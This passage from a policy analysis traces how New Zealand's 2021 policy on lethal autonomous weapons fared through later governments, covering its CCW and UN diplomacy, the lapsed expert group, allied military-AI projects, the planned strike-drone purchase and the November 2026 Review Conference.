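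The December conference strengthened the case for negotiating elsewhere. On 17 December it gave the expert group ten days of meetings in 2022 to consider proposals and "possible measures", but did not instruct it to negotiate a treaty. Human Rights Watch held Russia, the United States, India and Israel mainly responsible for this outcome. Eleven months later, in a report on alternative ways to negotiate, Human Rights Watch (2022) was still urging governments to start a process elsewhere.

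### Opposition parties, industry and other governments

Few other responses are on record. The opposition National and ACT parties appear to have issued no statement on the policy, and same-day reports by RNZ and Newshub quoted only Twyford. Cabinet could adopt the policy without a vote in Parliament, so neither party had to take a position.

The technology sector commented mostly before the decision. In June, Graeme Muller, chief executive of the industry body NZTech, wrote that he had never expected the AI Forum to engage in New Zealand's disarmament strategy. He thought the weapons raised "profound legal and ethical questions" and that emerging technologies needed careful consideration. No industry group seems to have commented publicly on the final policy. Hughes credited officials with securing the industry's agreement, which is plausible given Twyford's assurances, but no company clearly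 endorsed the policy in public.

The Red Cross does not appear to have responded to New Zealand specifically either. Foreign governments were also quiet. By late December, Human Rights Watch counted New Zealand among 40 countries that had called for new law. Governments opposed to a treaty could still block it in Geneva, so they had little reason to criticise another supporter. National's silence mattered more, because it left unclear what the party would do with the policy once it returned to office, as it did in 2023.

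## Have later governments kept to the policy?

Later governments have mostly kept to the policy in diplomacy. The National-led government that took office in November 2023 reconfirmed it within about two months, and New Zealand's diplomats have kept asking for binding rules. But New Zealand has done little to lead the effort, although ministers in 2021 hoped it would, and the arrangements for developing the policy at home have lapsed. New Zealand's known defence purchases don't break the policy, partly because it contains so little about what the country itself may buy.

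### From discussion to a draft text

The first setback came within three weeks of the announcement. At the December 2021 Review Conference, New Zealand wanted a "forward-leaning mandate" for the expert group, but the group got only ten more days of discussion. It is hard to blame New Zealand, because the countries that withheld consensus were far more powerful and had made up their minds.

In 2023 New Zealand also co-sponsored a UN General Assembly resolution that asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views on autonomous weapons and report on them. MFAT's *New Zealand Disarmament and Arms Control Strategy 2024-2026* says New Zealand promoted such initiatives "in recognition of the limits of the CCW". Every UN member sits in the Assembly, whereas in 2024 the CCW had 126 parties, most of them in the "Global North". Co-sponsoring the resolution was consistent with Cabinet's decision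 to stay open to other forums, though the resolution led only to a report, not to negotiations.

The CCW talks also became more concrete that year, when members told the expert group to draft "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The last phrase left open whether the resulting agreement would be legally binding. From 2024 the Netherlands, which chaired the group, wrote a "rolling text" and revised it from session to session. By the time New Zealand's diplomats had this draft to negotiate, they were working for a new government.

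### National keeps the policy

Ministers in the new government reconfirmed the 2021 position in January 2024. Soon afterwards, Nicholas Clutterbuck, New Zealand's deputy representative at the disarmament talks in Geneva, reported this to the expert group on lethal autonomous weapons. In his statement, which MFAT published as *CCW Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, he repeated the aim of banning some autonomous weapons and regulating others.

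The policy could easily have disappeared with the Labour government, since it came from a minister outside Cabinet. It may have survived because it imposes no legal duties on New Zealand until states agree on a treaty, and because it already allowed the Defence Force to work with allies. A government that cared more about defence ties than Twyford did therefore had little reason to repeal it.

In its submission to the UN that May, the New Zealand government said it did not think a blanket ban would "be constructive or gain broad support at this time". This made explicit what ministers had decided in 2021 and was not a retreat, because Cabinet had never sought a blanket ban.

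The submission's wording on treaty negotiations is better evidence of caution. In it, New Zealand "takes note" of the October 2023 joint call by the UN Secretary-General and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross for states to launch negotiations, which is diplomatic wording that stops short of endorsement. MFAT also argues in the submission that international work on human control "needs to accelerate".

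The ambition to lead also faded. Cabinet had wanted New Zealand to try to lead a coalition, but in the 2024 strategy officials planned to work with "likeminded partners to lay the foundation for multilateral agreement". Autonomous weapons came last among the strategy's seven objectives. The order may mean little, but officials explicitly named nuclear disarmament as the top priority and cited limited resources as a reason to choose their efforts carefully.

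Other countries convened the meetings. Austria held a large conference on autonomous weapons in Vienna in April 2024, and New Zealand endorsed the chair's summary, as MFAT later told the expert group. New Zealand does not appear to have hosted a comparable conference or formed a core group of its own. Clutterbuck praised the "political leadership" of the countries holding such events, but such praise was not what Cabinet had asked for.

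### The joint statement of 2025

New Zealand became more assertive in 2025. That September, it joined 41 other states in telling the expert group that the rolling text was good enough to negotiate from. Brazil read the statement on behalf of 39 CCW members and three observers. These states wanted to negotiate within the CCW and thought negotiators could settle any remaining differences later.

The text they endorsed resembles New Zealand's policy. According to Brazil's *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025), it followed the two-tier approach, banning some weapons and restricting the design and use of others. The signatories also saw growing agreement on "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which could help clarify "sufficient human control or oversight", a term New Zealand's ministers had left undefined.

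France, Germany, Norway and Pakistan were among the 42. Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States, New Zealand's partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, were not. This is the clearest case since 2021 of New Zealand taking a public position on these weapons that its closest security partners would not share. However, the statement called only for negotiations on "an instrument" and did not require it to be binding, so it did not commit the other signatories to the binding rules that New Zealand still demanded.

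In October 2025 New Zealand was also "a main sponsor" of the General Assembly's latest resolution on autonomous weapons, according to MFAT's *2025 UNGA First Committee Cluster statement* (2025). It had supported Austria's resolution the year before. The 2025 resolution won 156 votes, but Stop Killer Robots called it a "modest approach" because it did not launch treaty negotiations. Its sponsors had chosen to support the Geneva talks rather than compete with them. That was reasonable while the expert group was making progress, but it also meant that the countries blocking a treaty in Geneva faced no immediate prospect of negotiations elsewhere.

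Brazil delivered an updated statement for 47 countries at the group's final session, which ended on 4 September 2026. New Zealand probably supported this version too, since it repeated a position New Zealand had already taken. According to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), 76 states had backed negotiations on the basis of the text, in individual or joint statements. Seventy of them were members of the convention. They made up a majority of its members, but under the consensus rule a majority is not enough to start negotiations.

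Automated Decision Research, which monitors the talks for Stop Killer Robots, also counted how often countries spoke at the March 2026 session. Its list of the most active speakers includes Austria, Ireland, Norway, Singapore and Switzerland, several of them similar in size to New Zealand, but not New Zealand itself. Countries that speak more don't necessarily have more influence, and small delegations often rely on joint statements.

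### Voluntary agreements

In early 2024 New Zealand endorsed the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a US-led set of voluntary commitments. Campaigners had warned in 2021 that such agreements might take the place of a treaty. MFAT describes the declaration as an interim measure on the way to binding rules, which is how Cabinet had said New Zealand should treat such agreements. Clutterbuck told the expert group that voluntary initiatives "are not a substitute for new rules and limits".

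New Zealand's later conduct supports this. After endorsing the declaration, it still sponsored the 2025 resolution and joined the call for negotiations, so the campaigners' fear looks mistaken about New Zealand. But Twyford hoped that voluntary agreements would build support for binding rules, and the declaration did not bring the United States, its sponsor and the country that mattered most, any closer to accepting a treaty.

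New Zealand was less willing to join another voluntary effort, the summits on responsible military AI that the Netherlands led in 2023 and 2024. It sent one person to them, while Australia sent about half a dozen. It did not endorse the first summit's call or the second's blueprint, although its Five Eyes partners did. The RNZ journalist Phil Pennington (2025) reported this along with criticism from Toby Walsh, an Australian AI professor on an international commission that grew out of the summits. Walsh thought that signing was "not a great ask" and that New Zealand had become "less and less engaged" over the previous decade.

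The government replied that military AI initiatives had multiplied, so it was concentrating on the UN and the American declaration. "New Zealand's voice is clear," said Todd McClay, the associate foreign minister. This is a sensible way for a small foreign ministry to ration effort, and a treaty would most likely start at the UN. But it explains the small delegation better than the missing endorsements, which would have taken almost no effort. National isn't solely to blame for those, because Labour was still in government when the first summit took place in February 2023.

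### Who looks after the policy

Twyford lost the disarmament portfolio that same month, after Chris Hipkins replaced Ardern as prime minister. When National formed its coalition in November 2023, it did not appoint a disarmament minister and gave oversight to McClay, who was also trade minister. It was the second time a National-led government had downgraded the portfolio.

The policy stayed in place after the post of disarmament minister was abolished, but no minister was dedicated to promoting it. The policy had come only after Twyford took the job, so the loss of a dedicated minister probably helps explain why New Zealand has since supported other countries' initiatives more than it has started its own. Twyford, who was by then Labour's disarmament spokesperson and so not a neutral judge, said in March 2025 that he was "just not seeing evidence" that the government considered the issue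 a priority.

The working group set up in 2022 has stopped meeting. Its outside members included the AI researchers Alistair Knott and Michael Witbrock. According to Pennington, the group met only a few times before MFAT "pulled the plug" in 2024, but MFAT describes the meetings as "currently paused".

Cabinet had left the policy's main terms for officials and experts to work out. In its 2024 submission, MFAT added much reasoning about the risks but did not explain how predictable a weapon must be or how much control is "sufficient". It noted that diplomats had debated several competing phrases for human control and that governments were still some way from an answer. By then, New Zealand had stopped convening the group it had created to help find one.

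The decision also seems inconsistent with what officials were writing at the time. They promised in the 2024 strategy to keep working with academics and civil society, and complained in the submission that outside organisations were losing practical access to the Geneva talks. They warned that "marginalising these voices" could undermine humanitarian law. MFAT can still consult experts informally, but a standing group would have given outsiders a regular chance to question the ministry's assumptions.

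It is not yet clear who will take over the policy after the general election of 7 November 2026. The News International's *NZ announces PM Luxon as acting finance minister* (2026) reports that in early December the National Party was negotiating with its previous partners, ACT and New Zealand First, and with a new party, Opportunity. Prime Minister Christopher Luxon remained in office with a caretaker government, and on 6 December he reassigned the portfolios of five departing ministers. 1News' *Luxon steps in as acting finance minister as five ministers depart* (2026) lists the five. McClay is not among them, so he has probably kept the disarmament portfolio for now. Whether the next government restores a separate disarmament minister will be an early sign of how much it intends to do.

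### Working with allies

Twyford promised that the policy would not stop New Zealand's forces from working with their partners, and so far it hasn't. In March 2025 the Defence Force took part in Project Convergence, a US Army programme that tests ways of combining soldiers with AI and robotic systems. Pennington compares the technology with a 2018 Defence Force report that described satellites and AI finding battlefield targets "for killer robots". In July 2026 New Zealand joined another US project to accelerate the use of AI in warfare, which the United States calls "pivotal", according to the Otago Daily Times' *NZ joins US project to accelerate AI warfighting* (2026).

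University of Canterbury academics worried in August 2021 that New Zealand might be shut out of allied exercises if it led a movement to regulate these weapons. New Zealand has since campaigned for a treaty and has still been invited to exercises. This is only weak evidence that campaigning for a treaty and exercising with allies are compatible in the long run, because New Zealand has not led the movement and its partners have no reason to object while there is no treaty.

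Taking part in such projects doesn't breach the policy either. Software that suggests a target to a soldier, who then decides whether to fire, falls outside Cabinet's definition of an autonomous weapon. But an allied system could combine satellite images and radio intercepts, mark a truck as a missile launcher and send its position to a New Zealand crew with thirty seconds to approve the strike. The crew would make the decision but have no real chance to check that the truck was a launcher. The policy's concern with human control applies to this case at least as much as to some autonomous weapons, but its proposed rules might not cover it.

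At a conference in India in March 2025, Luxon called for new norms on military AI to ensure "human responsibility in conflict" and said that "rules are giving way to power". According to RNZ, officials told ministers in January 2024 that AI offered greater speed and accuracy, but that people must oversee it so that forces distinguish civilians from military targets and someone is held responsible for violations. These principles don't specify how much time or information the person approving a strike should have.

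New Zealand has considered joining part of AUKUS, the security pact that Australia, Britain and the United States announced in September 2021. Under that part, members share advanced military technology, including AI and autonomous systems. Scholars have complained that the caveats in New Zealand's policy leave it unclear how it would apply. If a New Zealand university wrote software for coordinating drones and Australia later put it in a weapon that failed Cabinet's test, the policy doesn't settle whether New Zealand should have shared the software. New Zealand's policy is to seek international limits on "development", but it includes no guidance on what to do before those limits exist.

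### The strike drones

In July 2026, Defence Minister Chris Penk began the process of buying long-range strike drones, which fly to a target and explode instead of returning. This raised the most direct question about whether New Zealand's own forces were keeping to the policy. Penk's announcement, *Defence Force to modernise with strike drones* (New Zealand Government, 2026), describes the drones as "human-operated, non-autonomous systems" and a cheaper alternative to missiles. His predecessor, Judith Collins, had also said that the government did not intend to buy autonomous killer drones.

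The Defence Force wants kamikaze drones in service by October 2027 and may spend up to $300 million, according to News Wire's *New Zealand Defence Force plans to have kamikaze drones in service* (2026), which draws on RNZ's reporting of tender documents. A crew of no more than three should be able to fire the drones from a hidden truck. The drones would link to an American command system.

Penk's description is accurate if an operator chooses a fixed target, such as a runway, and the drone simply flies there. But long-range drones have to keep working when an enemy jams their radio link and satellite navigation. They then need onboard software to find their way, and manufacturers can also use such software to recognise targets. A drone that searches an area for a given type of radar and attacks the one it finds would be an autonomous weapon by Cabinet's definition, even if a person launched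 it.

The drones' required capabilities could still change after Penk's announcement, because the government will confirm them during the purchase. The government could remove most of the doubt about whether the drones fit the 2021 policy by requiring in the contract that a person select each specific target, and by publishing at least a summary of the weapons review.

Buying an autonomous version would not necessarily break the 2021 policy. Cabinet wanted to regulate many such weapons rather than ban them, and the navy's Phalanx guns already have an automatic mode. The Defence Force also uses AI to launch decoys automatically against incoming torpedoes or missiles. A drone that hunts for targets far from its crew would be a much bigger step than either. If New Zealand bought one before countries had agreed on strict rules, it would find it harder to argue for those rules abroad.

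### The November 2026 Review Conference

The expert group finished its work in September 2026 with an agreed text. *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports that Nicole van Rooijen, who heads Stop Killer Robots, accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken it. The Review Conference, which had to decide what to do with the text, opened in Geneva on 16 November, nine days after New Zealand's election. New Zealand's delegation therefore represented a caretaker government and presumably relied on the existing policy.

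The talks ended after 4 a.m. on Saturday 21 November. Some formal meetings had been cancelled because of Russian objections to the rules of procedure, and negotiators had spent hours on a few words. About 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon, according to Farge (2026) in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028*, a Reuters report, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The convention's 128 members agreed to two years of work towards an international instrument, without deciding whether it would be binding.

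The conference agreed to "elaborate" an instrument because some countries had refused to accept the word "negotiate", its Swiss president, Julien Thoeni, told AFP in *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). He expected the work to establish which weapons humanitarian law forbids and which ones states can regulate, much the same division as in New Zealand's policy.

The outcome therefore matches what New Zealand wanted more closely in content than in legal force. It is also a clear advance on the 2021 mandate, which only let the experts consider proposals. Thoeni called it a significant achievement, while Stop Killer Robots called it "watered-down" and Human Rights Watch "disappointing". A diplomat from a country that supports new law told Reuters that it "could have been much worse". The diplomat's view seems about right, because states now have an agreed task and a deadline,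 but the opponents of a treaty have given up very little.

If the two years produce only a voluntary instrument, Cabinet's policy would allow New Zealand to accept it as an interim measure and keep asking for a treaty. The policy would also allow New Zealand to help start negotiations elsewhere, which some observers and former military officials already recommend. In 2025, Walsh considered the UN ineffective because any country could easily veto a proposal, but Twyford thought its debates could lead to a separate treaty that no country could veto, as happened with landmines. Within the CCW, the instrument will need consensus again in 2028, including from Russia and the United States.
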